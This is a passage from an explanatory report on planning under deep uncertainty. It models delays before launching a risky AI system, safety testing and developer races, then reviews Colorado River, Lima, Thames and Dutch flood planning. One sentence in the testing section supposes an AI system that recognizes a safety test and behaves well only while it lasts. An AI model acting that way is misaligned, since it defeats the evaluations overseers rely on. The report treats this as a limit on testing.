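|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% | 68% | 24% |
| 15 years | 59% | 48% | 99% | 49% |
| 47 years | 31% | 7% | 79% | 79% |
| 141 years | 5% | 4% | 19% | 100% |

The best compromise between Ruth and Omar is a delay of about 47 years, which gives each of them 79 percent of what they could have had. The leader gets only 7 percent, because he will almost certainly die before the launch. Ruth gets 79 percent even though, at the model's death rate, 69 percent of the people now alive would die before the launch and the rest would still face a 31 percent risk. If the leader's score counts as well, the best compromise is a delay of about 15 years, and the leader and Omar each get less than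 half.

Slow progress is the main reason it is hard to find a date that suits both Omar and Ruth. It lengthens Omar's ideal delay from 30 years to 141, while Ruth's best date is only about 20 years away because people keep dying.

### Where compromise fails

Scenario discovery can show how unusual this case is. Suppose the analyst samples *P* evenly from 5 to 95 percent and *k* evenly from 0.01 to 0.2, and counts a future as a failure if no delay gives both Ruth and Omar at least 80 percent. The failures nearly fill a single box, with *P* above about 45 percent and *k* below about 0.02. A future falls in the box only if risk is high and progress is slow. With a risk of 80 percent but *k* at 0.1, for example, a 20-year delay gives Ruth 96 percent and Omar 92 percent.

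This search lets the developer choose the delay after learning *P* and *k*. A developer who commits in advance to a ten-year delay fails Ruth or Omar in about 31 percent of the sampled futures. The box with *P* above 50 percent and *k* below 0.1 contains 73 percent of these failures (its coverage), and 96 percent of the sampled futures in the box are failures (its density).

Separate searches identify the futures in which a ten-year delay fails each party. For Omar, these are futures in which ten years isn't long enough to make a dangerous system safe. Ruth has these failures too, plus a small group in which the system was fairly safe to begin with and the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. When *k* is 0.02, this happens if *P* is below about 9 percent. The leader finds the delay acceptable only if an immediate launch would carry a risk of roughly 75 percent or more, because then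 he has little to lose by waiting.

### How wrong the risk estimate can be

An info-gap analysis returns to the first case and tests how far *P* could rise above the estimate of 20 percent before a policy fails to meet a requirement. Ruth might require at least 1,000 expected years of life for the average person, while Omar might require a risk of at most 15 percent at launch.

| Delay | Error tolerated: at least 1,000 years | Error tolerated: launch risk at most 15% |
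|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | misses at the estimate |
| 5 years | 60% | 24% |
| 10 years | 24% | 104% |

The five-year delay is more robust under Ruth's requirement, which it still meets if *P* is really 32 percent. The ten-year delay is far more robust under Omar's, which it meets for *P* up to 41 percent. Both analyses use the same estimate and consider the same error. The ranking reverses because waiting always lowers the launch risk, but a long wait uses up most of the margin above 1,000 years before the error is considered.

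An overestimate of *k* leads to the same reversal. With five years of delay, Ruth's requirement holds even if *k* is 94 percent lower than expected, but with ten years it holds only if *k* is no more than 21 percent lower. For Omar's requirement, the limit is 42 percent with five years and 71 percent with ten. Calling either delay "the robust choice" therefore involves choosing whose requirement to use.

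Gan treats the unknown pace of safety progress as the central problem. In his model, a regulator promises both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit of 12 months on delay, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. He sets the numbers to match the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements. Before any safety work, the final system's risk is about 57 times the ceiling, so it has to be halved almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer uses all its computing power for safety research, so reaching the ceiling takes about 17 months.

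Development would take 18 months at full speed, or 30 months with the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, nobody can keep both promises. One workable policy devotes the first year entirely to safety and then follows the normal development path, using the growth in computing power to continue safety work alongside it. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. In info-gap terms, it tolerates an error of 31 percent, and the most any policy can tolerate is 43 percent. At the 69 percent level, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in Gan's main full-speed case.

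### Launching only after a passed test

All the policies so far fix the launch date in advance, but a rule that depends on evidence can do better. Suppose the 20 percent risk is an average over two possibilities: an 80 percent chance that the system is sound, with a risk of 5 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it is flawed, with a risk of 80 percent. The developer runs one test, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk.

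The system passes 80 percent of the time. The risk is 8.75 percent after a pass and 65 percent after a failure. Under the simplest rule, the developer launches immediately after a pass and otherwise does ten more years of safety work before launching. This rule gives each party most of the best result they could get from any rule using the same test: 97 percent for the leader, almost 100 percent for Ruth and 91 percent for Omar.

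All three now clear the 90 percent threshold, which no fixed delay could achieve. The leader waits in only one case in five, and Omar gets his delay in the cases where it does the most good. A longer wait of 20 years after a failure gives the leader and Omar 94 percent each and Ruth 99 percent.

The result depends on how well the test detects flawed systems. If a flawed system failed the test only half the time, the ten-year rule would give Omar 88 percent and miss the threshold. A pass would be even less informative if the system recognized the test and behaved well only while it lasted.

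Bostrom models repeated tests in more detail. The developer starts with the seven equally likely risk levels described at the beginning. Safety progress is again fastest just after the system exists, and a new test follows each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. About every 18 days, the developer decides whether to launch or keep working. Bostrom finds the best rule by calculating backward from the last possible date. The calculation includes discounting, better life after the launch and mild risk aversion.

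The tests are crude and rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but a very dangerous system tends to fail them repeatedly. If the system is available now and progress slows to 5 percent a year after the initial burst, the average delay under the best rule is 1.4 years for a system that starts at 1 percent risk, 4.9 years for one at 50 percent, and 8.9 years for one at 99 percent.

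Bostrom also compares the testing rule with the best single pause for a developer who has the same initial beliefs but no tests. This table shows four of his eight scenarios, with delays counted from the date the system becomes available.

| System available; progress after the initial burst | Average delay, no tests | Average delay, tests | Average risk, no tests | Average risk, tests | Gain in utility |
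|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now; 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| Now; 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| In 5 years; 10% a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| In 20 years; 10% a year | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Testing helps people alive today in every scenario, though sometimes only slightly. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that tests are useful only if decision makers are willing to act on the results.

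The second row shows that testing can leave Omar slightly worse off. With tests, the developer launches two years sooner on average and accepts 1.5 percentage points more risk. That is a good trade for people who might die in those two years. But at a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, launching two years sooner adds only about 0.2 points to humanity's chance of surviving until the launch. Based on the table's averages, Omar's chance of a good future falls from about 84 to 83 percent. He should therefore want the same tests with a stricter rule for launching. Ruth and Omar could both agree to "launch only after testing" and still disagree sharply about how many passes are enough.

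A regulator may not know how a developer learns about danger or what the developer wants. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models this problem, assuming that people learn both by advancing a technology and by waiting. Advancing is risky because it can't be undone, while waiting keeps open the option of stopping later. In the model, speed limits that adapt over time are robust to how the developer learns and what it wants, and they are the only robust mechanism that the regulator would still want to follow later. This result supports conditional rules over fixed dates, if someone can enforce the limit.

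### Rivals

The model's most serious omission is other developers. Suppose a rival will launch in one year whatever happens, with a less careful design that would carry a 40 percent risk today and 36 percent by then. A plan to wait ten years would then end with the rival's launch. Under that plan, the leader gets 72 percent of his best result in the first table, Ruth gets 78 percent of hers and Omar gets 66 percent of his, so all three would do better if their own developer launched immediately. The rival may likewise believe that its own design is the more careful one and that the other developer will launch in a year.

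Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous potential disaster won't slow such a race. In a simplified version of his argument, the first to launch succeeds with probability 1 − *p* and wins a prize *W*, while a failure imposes a loss *D* on both sides. Going first is worth (1 − *p*) · *W* − *p* · *D*, and going second is worth −*p* · *D*. The difference is (1 − *p*) · *W*, which doesn't depend on *D*, so each side prefers to go first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players launch despite a negative expected value. He proposes shrinking it by making developers liable for harm and by sharing the winner's prize.

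The loss cancels because the second player faces the same catastrophe whether or not it holds back. If restraint by one side made the catastrophe less likely, *D* would matter again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models such a case, in which two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing allows maximum safety. If losing control is bad enough compared with the prize for winning, even a purely self-interested state does better by pausing.

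At lower costs, their model has several possible outcomes. Both states may race, or the one ahead may pause while the one behind tries to overtake it. In another case, a joint pause would last if it began, but each state races because it doesn't trust the other. However, their model favors pausing because it assumes that a pause brings maximum safety, whereas in the model above, a ten-year delay still leaves a 7 percent risk.

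Whether one firm's restraint leads its rivals to hold back depends partly on whether they can see it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm. If each firm sees the other stop immediately, neither goes past the point where the added risk outweighs the proportional gain in profit from advancing alone, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes.

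The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. When each firm thinks its rival is likely to be the type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both an immediate stop and an endless race are possible. As detection gets faster, outcomes can then worsen before they improve, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. An analyst extending the worked model would therefore add at least three uncertain factors: the rival's lead or lag, the time needed to detect a stop, and the trust between the firms.

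### Other omissions

The model also assumes that risk falls over time, whether or not anybody pays for safety research. It treats every catastrophe as total and every success as equally good. It also keeps *m* and *h* constant until the launch. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply as superintelligence approaches, they are more likely to rise than fall, perhaps because of new weapons or war. Such a rise would make waiting more dangerous.

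Unlike the leader in the model, the people with real control might be healthy and middle-aged. Bostrom notes that if the decision always belongs to people who can wait a few decades, each new group might postpone the launch again, and it might never happen.

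## What happened when water planners used these methods

A planning method can work at one stage and fail at the next, because officials may ignore a real weakness that analysts find, or follow good advice and then meet conditions that nobody tested. For each case, it therefore helps to ask whether the analysis found real weaknesses or useful policies, whether the decision followed the analysis, and whether the result held up. The Colorado River is the hardest test, because planners there have used RDM and related methods since 2012 and the seven states that share the river are now in open conflict.

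### The 2012 study of the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 compact divides it between the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). According to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River's next 10 years*, the compact granted each basin 7.5 million acre-feet a year, based on an average flow of 18 million. (An acre-foot is about 1.2 million liters.) But the flow averaged only 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024. Two reservoirs store most of the water: Lake Powell, which releases it to the Lower Basin, and Lake Mead, farther downstream.

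The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the large dams on the Colorado River, worked with RAND on a study of the basin's water supply and demand, which the bureau published in 2012. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves et al., 2013) describes RAND's part. Groves and colleagues combined four sets of river flows, six demand forecasts and two ways of running the reservoirs after 2026 to produce 23,508 futures.

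They counted it as a failure if Lake Mead fell below an elevation of 1,000 feet. Scenario discovery showed that this usually happened when the river's long-run average flow was below 15 million acre-feet and an eight-year dry spell averaged less than 13 million. A second failure, in which the Upper Basin couldn't send enough water downstream to satisfy the compact, took drier conditions, with a long-run average below 13.8 million and an eight-year average below 11.2 million.

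People in the basin had proposed more than 150 ways to find or save water, including desalination, reuse, and conservation by cities and farms. The team built four portfolios from these proposals. One prioritized reliability, and another prioritized low energy use and environmental protection. A third included every option in either of the first two, and a fourth included only the options in both. In the model, planners added options when they saw warning signs such as low reservoirs. All four portfolios made failures rarer, but none prevented them in the driest futures. The fourth portfolio is a simple way to look for agreement between people with different priorities, since both sides had already chosen everything in it.

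The analysis found a real weakness. From 2012 to 2021 the river's flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year, well below the level in the warning about Lake Mead. But the study had no authority to change how anyone used the river, and no agency adopted any of its portfolios as policy. The states agreed on a drought plan in 2019, and the government revised its rules in 2024, yet storage in the two reservoirs kept falling.

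In its *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation admits that the probability-based projections in earlier planning hadn't conveyed the real risks and had contributed to weak protection against the drought. That is a failure of the older methods, and it also suggests that the 2012 findings had too little influence on the rules that followed.

### Testing the rules for after 2026

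The rules for sharing shortages and running the two reservoirs dated from 2007 and were due to expire in 2026. Reclamation formally began the process of replacing them in June 2023, and this time it used robust methods for the official comparison of options. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft statement, calls this the first use of such methods for a decision in the basin that explicitly evaluated many kinds of resources. ("DMDU" stands for decision making under deep uncertainty.)

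The agency simulated each option in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It measured robustness as the share of futures in which an option met a goal. Each goal had a quantity, a threshold, a preferred direction and a required frequency. One goal was for Lake Powell's elevation to stay above 3,500 feet in 100 percent of months. Below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity, and water can leave only through outlets that engineers don't trust for prolonged use.

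Reclamation then used PRIM to find the flows at which each option failed. It searched one flow statistic at a time, such as the average over the driest ten years, so that each result would be a single number people could compare with the historical record. It set each limit so that about 90 percent of the futures predicted to pass did pass.

This table shows some of the results from the final statement. The cuts include assumed reductions for Mexico, and the shares cover the years 2027 to 2039. The last column gives a threshold for the average flow over the first ten years. If the flow is at or below that threshold, Lake Powell would probably fall under 3,500 feet at least once.

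| Option | Largest yearly cut downstream (million acre-feet) | Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Mead stays above 975 feet | Flow at which Powell fails (million acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply driven, cuts by legal priority | 2.1 | 35% | 69% | 12.5 |
| Supply driven, cuts in proportion | 2.1 | 35% | 81% | 12.5 |
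| Enhanced coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |
| Government's preferred option, as modeled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |

The last column is probably the most useful. The river averaged 12.1 million acre-feet from 2016 to 2025, and Reclamation expects the average for 2017 to 2026 to be about 11.5 million, the lowest for any ten years on record. If the next decade also averages about 11.5 million, basic coordination and both supply-driven options will probably fail at Lake Powell. Taking no action would fail at the average flow of every ten-year period since 1906. The preferred option would fail only if the flow dropped about 12 percent below 11.5 million, to 10.1 million.

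The shares of futures are less reliable because, like the town's pass rates, they depend on the sample. The 400 flow sequences in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) come from five sources. Thirty-six replay the years since 1988, 64 come from climate models, 100 combine a drying trend with larger swings, 50 are built from a severe drought in the sixteenth century, and 150 combine older climate projections with patterns from tree rings.

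The agency picked the last two groups to fill gaps in the first three. Before doing so, it removed 996 of the 5,600 candidates in the final group because they were suspiciously wet. These choices seem sensible for a stress test, though not for a forecast.

No option did well in every future. In futures where the river averaged less than 10 million acre-feet over the decade, Lake Mead was below 975 feet in 56 percent of months under maximum flexibility and in 49 percent under the preferred option. Reclamation concludes that even cuts of unprecedented size may not stabilize the reservoirs if the river becomes that dry. Better analysis or politics would not remove this limit on what any rules can achieve with so little water.

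### What the government adopted

On August 21, 2026, the Department of the Interior, which oversees Reclamation, adopted the preferred option in its *Record of Decision* (2026). The option is a ten-year framework under which the government will write new operating rules about every two years. At the time of the decision, the two reservoirs held 12.5 million acre-feet, the lowest combined storage since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

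The decision only partly followed the analysis. The government rejected the weakest options, but it also rejected the two that best protected Lake Powell, because they required larger average cuts or sent less water downstream. This is consistent with RDM, which leaves such trade-offs to officials.

A more serious problem is that the preferred option's scores don't describe a policy that anyone has adopted. The framework sets outer limits, such as a maximum cut of 3 million acre-feet for the three Lower Basin states. To test it, Reclamation had to assume how future officials would act within those limits. The Record of Decision states that the department isn't adopting the specific cuts in those assumptions. If officials wait longer or cut less than Reclamation assumed, the real policy will be less robust than the one it scored.

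The first set of rules is in the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). These rules cut the Lower Basin's water by 1.25 million acre-feet in both 2027 and 2028.

| State | Normal supply (acre-feet) | Cut (acre-feet) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 27% |
| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 10% |
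| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 17% |

This division depends on the three states signing agreements to carry it out. If they don't sign, the government will divide the same total according to existing law.

The rules for Lake Powell form an adaptive policy with a signpost, the lake's projected elevation. If the August projection puts the lake below 3,540 feet on October 1, Reclamation plans to release 7 million acre-feet over the following year. If that release would take the lake below 3,510 feet, Reclamation waits until April to set the total, which will normally be between 6 and 7 million acre-feet. Meanwhile, it can adjust the monthly releases. The projections use the median forecast of inflow, so the river should deliver less than projected about half the time. The monthly adjustments and the ten-foot margin above 3,500 feet are meant to absorb such errors.

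But the adaptive policy is vague where the danger is greatest. If Lake Powell is heading below 3,500 feet, or Lake Mead below 1,010, the policy only requires the government to consult the states and tribes about what to do. The parties would then have to settle the hardest question during an emergency.

It is too early to say whether the rules will hold up, since they have governed the reservoirs only since October.

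### Why the states still disagree

The seven states negotiated for years without reaching a long-term agreement, even after the Secretary of the Interior brought their governors together several times. The Lower Basin wanted mandatory cuts across the whole river. The Upper Basin replied that its users already lose water in dry years, when there is less snowmelt, and that reservoir releases should depend on how much water the river supplies. By June 2026, the talks had deadlocked during the river's worst water year on record (Myskow, 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*). Reclamation announced that it would impose a plan if the states couldn't agree on one.

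The plan did not end the dispute. *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan* (Cohen, 2026) collected complaints when the final statement came out in July. The Central Arizona Project, which carries river water to Phoenix and Tucson, supported the two-year cuts, which the Lower Basin states had proposed. But it argued that the framework for the years after 2028 was illegal, according to Know Your Water News' *Record of Decision and Operating Guidelines underscore need for 3-state deal*.

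The states' old agreements for the Colorado River expired on October 1 (Winslow, 2026, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired. What happens next?*). Nevada had already sued over the federal plan, and Arizona asked to join the case in mid-October (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada's Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). Arizona alleges that the cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government's Plan for the Colorado River*).

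By November 6, 2026, the federal government had asked for more time to answer Arizona's lawsuit over the Colorado River (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). No seven-state agreement or court ruling had been reported by early December, so the federal rules were in effect while their legality was in dispute.

Better analysis may have reduced the disagreement somewhat. Reclamation ran six training webinars and published a web tool that let anyone design reservoir rules and test them in thousands of possible futures. By November 2025 the tool had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies. The tool helped shape the maximum flexibility option, which began as a proposal from conservation groups. In a joint comment published by Audubon (2026), conservation groups praised the draft for no longer assuming that the river would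 soon recover.

The three Lower Basin states also offered large cuts, although record-low reservoirs might have persuaded them without any modeling. The United States signed a separate agreement with Mexico in September (Winslow 2026, *U.S. and Mexico strike Colorado River deal*).

There is no sign that the analysis narrowed the conflict between the two basins. One reason is how Reclamation framed the problem. Across its options, the largest Lower Basin cut ranged from 0.6 to 4 million acre-feet a year. The Upper Basin's contributions were voluntary in the preferred option and came to at most 0.2 million a year, and no option assumed more than 0.35 million. The web tool's built-in strategies likewise covered Lower Basin cuts and releases from Lake Powell. The policy levers therefore left out mandatory cuts in the Upper Basin, which the Lower Basin states wanted most.

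Reclamation had legal reasons for this. Its study area began at Lake Powell, and the Secretary's direct control over water deliveries applies to the lower river. But people could learn much less from the tools about a bargain between the basins than about ways to divide the Lower Basin's losses. The five headline measures also combined the Lower Basin's losses into one average instead of scoring each state separately, although separate scores had helped reveal conflicts among the utilities in North Carolina's Research Triangle.

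The states also have legal reasons to hold out. As in Ruth and Omar's bargaining, much depends on what happens if the talks fail. After 2028, unless water users agree otherwise, the government will distribute Lower Basin cuts by legal priority. The Central Arizona Project ranks behind most of California's users, so Arizona has the most to fear from that default. The Upper Basin states face no mandatory federal cut under the framework, so they have less reason to offer one. A state might also hope for a better result in court.

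In KUER's *'Everybody loses' if Colordao River compact heads to Supreme Court, experts say* (2026), Anne Castle, a former chair of the Upper Colorado River Commission, called it "very risky business" to leave questions about the compact to the nine Supreme Court justices.

The method succeeded at its main task, showing when each set of rules would fail. The analysis was poorly framed because, for legal reasons, it left out the disputed option of mandatory Upper Basin cuts. The states have failed to reach an agreement mostly for political reasons, since they disagreed about rights and fairness even when they could see the same reservoir forecasts. Including mandatory Upper Basin cuts in the model might have revealed a better compromise, but the states could still have rejected it.

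### Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. Lempert and Groves (2010) tested the agency's long-range plan in *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change*. The plan led to high costs when three things happened together: rainfall declined sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local groundwater basin.

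Letting the agency update the plan as conditions changed eliminated 72 percent of the high-cost outcomes. A stronger version eliminated more than 80 percent. In that version, the agency would expand groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, watch the balance of supply and demand, and invest in efficiency and stormwater capture if it saw shortages coming.

The analysis clearly found a weakness worth knowing about and a better policy. Its effect on what the agency built is harder to judge. Recycling and groundwater storage were already in the plan, so the main advice was to do them faster. The agency might have expanded both anyway, especially during California's later droughts.

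RAND also worked with the Metropolitan Water District, the wholesaler that serves about 19 million people in the region. Analysts tested its 2010 plan against different assumptions about demand, climate and imported supplies, then used the failures to choose signposts for the district to monitor. In its next major plan, the district replaced its single forecast with four scenarios, which combined high or low demand with stable or shrinking imports. This was a step in the direction the analysts recommended, but the district may also have been responding to a recent severe drought or following other agencies that were adopting scenarios at the time.

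Neither agency had to settle a dispute like the one between the Colorado River's two basins. Each had one board that could approve a plan and charge its customers for it. But both depend partly on imported water that other people control, and no local plan can guarantee that supply.

### Lima's master plan

Lima is a desert city of about ten million people. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, had a master plan with 14 large projects costing about $2.7 billion by 2040. Kalra and colleagues (2015) examined the plan in *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, a World Bank working paper. They simulated combinations of projects under many assumptions about climate and demand, and looked for an order of investment that would keep supplies reliable in as many futures as possible.

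The analysis showed that the utility could leave out some projects and save 25 percent of the cost, or more than $600 million, without giving up reliability. It also directed attention to demand management, pricing and other measures besides construction. Kalra and colleagues report that the analysis helped the utility win support from the agencies that regulate it and approve its budget.

Lima is the clearest success among these cases on the first two questions. It also shows that a robust plan need not be expensive. But the people who did the analysis also wrote the account of its influence, and the $600 million was a projected saving. Whether the utility saves that much depends on what it builds over the following decades, how much water the mountains supply and whether later governments keep to the plan.

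The parties in Lima also had more in common than the Colorado states did. The utility, its regulators and the budget agencies could all gain from a cheaper plan that was equally reliable, and the analysis found waste that few people would fight to keep. Lima is therefore a poor guide to disputes in which any water one party gains must come from another.

### Info-gap analysis in English water planning

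Water companies in England plan at least 25 years ahead. They traditionally add a safety margin, called headroom, to the expected difference between supply and demand. Korteling, Dessai and Kapelan (2013) argue in *Using Information-Gap Decision Theory for Water Resources Planning Under Severe Uncertainty* that this method covers only one point in a range of possible errors. They used info-gap analysis to test reservoirs, transfers and ways to reduce demand over a much wider range.

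The ranking of the options changed as the horizon of uncertainty grew. Some that looked worse than their rivals near the estimate did better when the climate and demand were far from it, and a planner who considered only the usual headroom would have missed this. Measures such as efficient appliances and rainwater collection did as well as some new supplies if at least half of the population adopted them. That is a demanding condition because adoption, unlike building a reservoir, depends on the public's choices.

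The preferred option also depended on values. Larger reservoirs did best when the only goal was to have enough water. When Korteling and colleagues added other criteria, the preference shifted toward combinations of rainwater collection, household wastewater reuse, efficiency and regional transfers.

The study was a demonstration, and no English company appears to have based its official plan on an info-gap result. The comparison of info-gap analysis and RDM for London's water supply was also research. These studies therefore answer only the first question. They found a weakness in the standard method but provide no evidence about how info-gap plans perform once carried out.

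### Why so few studies reach a decision

Published studies of these methods far outnumber the decisions known to have followed from them. In *Barriers and opportunities for robust decision making approaches to support climate change adaptation in the developing world*, Bhave and colleagues (2016) found few applications in poorer countries. They identified the lack of examples from real decisions as an obstacle, since officials have little reason to trust a method that nobody like them has used. Other obstacles they listed were heavy demands for data, limited money and skills, and the difficulty of handling surprises. In *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, Stanton and Roelich (2021) also saw a gap between the published cases and the needs of decision-makers.

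An exact count would be hard to produce because researchers usually publish before officials decide, and an agency may adopt a recommendation it already favored. Even Reclamation, which had good reason to show that its approach was established, cites only two examples of the methods being used outside universities.

The Colorado process shows how much work these methods can take. Reclamation carried out more than 100 analyses for 17 kinds of resources, including fish, air quality and electricity. Setting the thresholds took three to six meetings for each resource, or 51 to 102 in total. The agency also wrote its own version of PRIM and linked its river model to many others. It could do this because it had funded research on the subject for more than a decade and already had a trusted model of the river. A small utility with short records and two engineers couldn't copy the process, though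 it could still test a few policies in a few dozen futures.

How well a method fits existing institutions may matter as much as money. Bhave and colleagues suggest using robust methods in environmental impact assessments because many governments already require these assessments. The Colorado analysis did this. US law required Reclamation to compare several options and publish their effects, so the robust analysis was part of the decision from the start, unlike the 2012 study. But the same process limited the analysis to actions the agency could take, which helped keep the Upper Basin's cuts out of the comparison.

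## What happened in climate and coastal planning

Coastal planners have to look further ahead than Colorado River dam operators, because a large storm barrier can take decades to plan and build. London has had an adaptive plan for its flood defenses since 2012, which is long enough to see whether officials change their approach when conditions change.

### London's flood defenses

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. Its operators close them when a storm threatens to push a high tide up the estuary. The barrier and about 330 kilometers of walls, embankments and smaller gates together protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, gives these figures in its monitoring review *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

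The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan fixes how high the defenses must be at each stage but lets the dates change. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency brings the dates forward. If it rises much faster, the agency can switch to a different pathway, such as a new barrier farther downstream. The agency finished its first full review of the plan in 2023, and *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the results.

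| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defenses upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the walls and attitudes to flood risk. One of the most important is how often the barrier closes. Closures cause wear and leave less time for maintenance, so the agency wants to keep the average at or below 50 a year. Higher walls upstream would let operators leave the gates open on more high tides, so the date for raising those walls depends on when closures will reach the limit.

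When the agency published its monitoring review, there had been no statistically significant increase in closures. Only three years had more than ten, although 2013–14 had 50. The agency moved the upstream deadline because of a forecast. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates closures under different assumptions about sea level, storm surges, tidal cycles and forecasting errors. In the simulations, peaks in the tidal cycle could bring the average to the limit sooner than the agency had thought.

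If the agency had relied on measurements alone, it would have expected a much smaller rise in sea level. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by 3.6 millimeters a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, it would rise by about 40 centimeters between 1990 and 2100. The agency plans for 1.15 meters, the highest of the official projections it considered. It was probably right to act on a forecast, since walls take years to plan.

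The review also gave a good reason to keep options open. In 2012, the agency had favored either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When it recalculated the costs and benefits, the alternatives had become much closer, so it kept all of them, including flood storage and a barrier at another site.

But the plan may already be running late. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in August that agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. That estimate is realistic, because the present barrier officially opened 31 years after the 1953 flood that led to it. A decision in 2040 would allow just enough time for a barrier in 2070, but a barrier needed by 2055 might have required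 a decision in 2025. The agency says it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

The plan's funding and legal authority are also less secure than its reputation suggests. The IET, an engineering institution, reported an estimated cost of £16 billion and a funding gap. The Environment Agency maintains only 12 percent of the fixed defenses, or 39 percent by length. In London, it can use an 1879 law to make other owners maintain theirs and recover the cost if they don't. Outside the area that law covers, it has no express power to force repairs.

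Nearly everyone wants to keep central London dry, so the plan has had to settle few deep conflicts over values. The clearest one concerns some outer parts of the estuary, where the agency expects flood risk to grow and plans to help people cope with it. The barrier, by contrast, protects central London against a storm tide with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. People in the outer estuary could reasonably ask why the acceptable risk is higher for them.

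### The Dutch Delta Programme

Since 2017, Dutch law has aimed to ensure that by 2050 nobody living behind the country's main dikes and dunes faces more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. The standards are stricter where a flood could kill many people or do great economic damage. This partly satisfies both people who care about fairness, because everyone behind the dikes and dunes gets the same minimum protection, and people who care about total damage, because extra money goes where the losses would be largest.

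The Netherlands also gives its adaptive plan more legal support than England does. A Delta Act, in force since 2012, requires the government to send parliament an updated Delta Programme every year. The act also created a fund, which has provided more than €1 billion a year on average. A delta commissioner, a post created by the same act, proposes the program and reports on its progress. The commissioner can't overrule ministers, provinces or the regional water authorities, but a government that wants to abandon the plan has to do so in public. Officials review the program's main choices every six years.

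One early change shows the benefit of waiting. In 2008, a government committee proposed raising the level of the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, by up to 1.5 meters. The higher lake would have stored more fresh water and could have kept draining into a rising sea by gravity, but towns around it would have had to rebuild dikes and harbors. In 2014, the government decided to install pumps instead and keep the average winter level unchanged until 2050, with a small rise possible later. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and their colleagues had used the lower Rhine delta to illustrate their pathways method, so the government and the researchers were working on the same problem.

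The Dutch program is a strong example of how to keep an adaptive plan going, but the sea has not yet risen enough to force the government's hardest decision, which is what land, if any, to give up. The Dutch had also managed flood defenses together for centuries before anyone drew a pathway map, so it is hard to tell how much the newer methods contributed.

### Louisiana's coastal plan

Louisiana has lost roughly 2,000 square miles of coastal land since the 1930s, partly because levees keep the Mississippi from depositing sediment in its wetlands. For the state's 2012 Coastal Master Plan, RAND helped build a computer tool to choose among several hundred projects. Other models first estimated how much land each project would build or save over 50 years and how much flood damage it would prevent. The tool then searched for the combination that best served both goals within a budget of about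 $50 billion and limits on resources such as river sediment.

Planners repeated the search with different budgets, priorities and assumptions about sea-level rise and sinking land, and used the results in public discussions. Repeating the search this way resembles RDM, but the planners tested a handful of environmental scenarios instead of thousands of futures.

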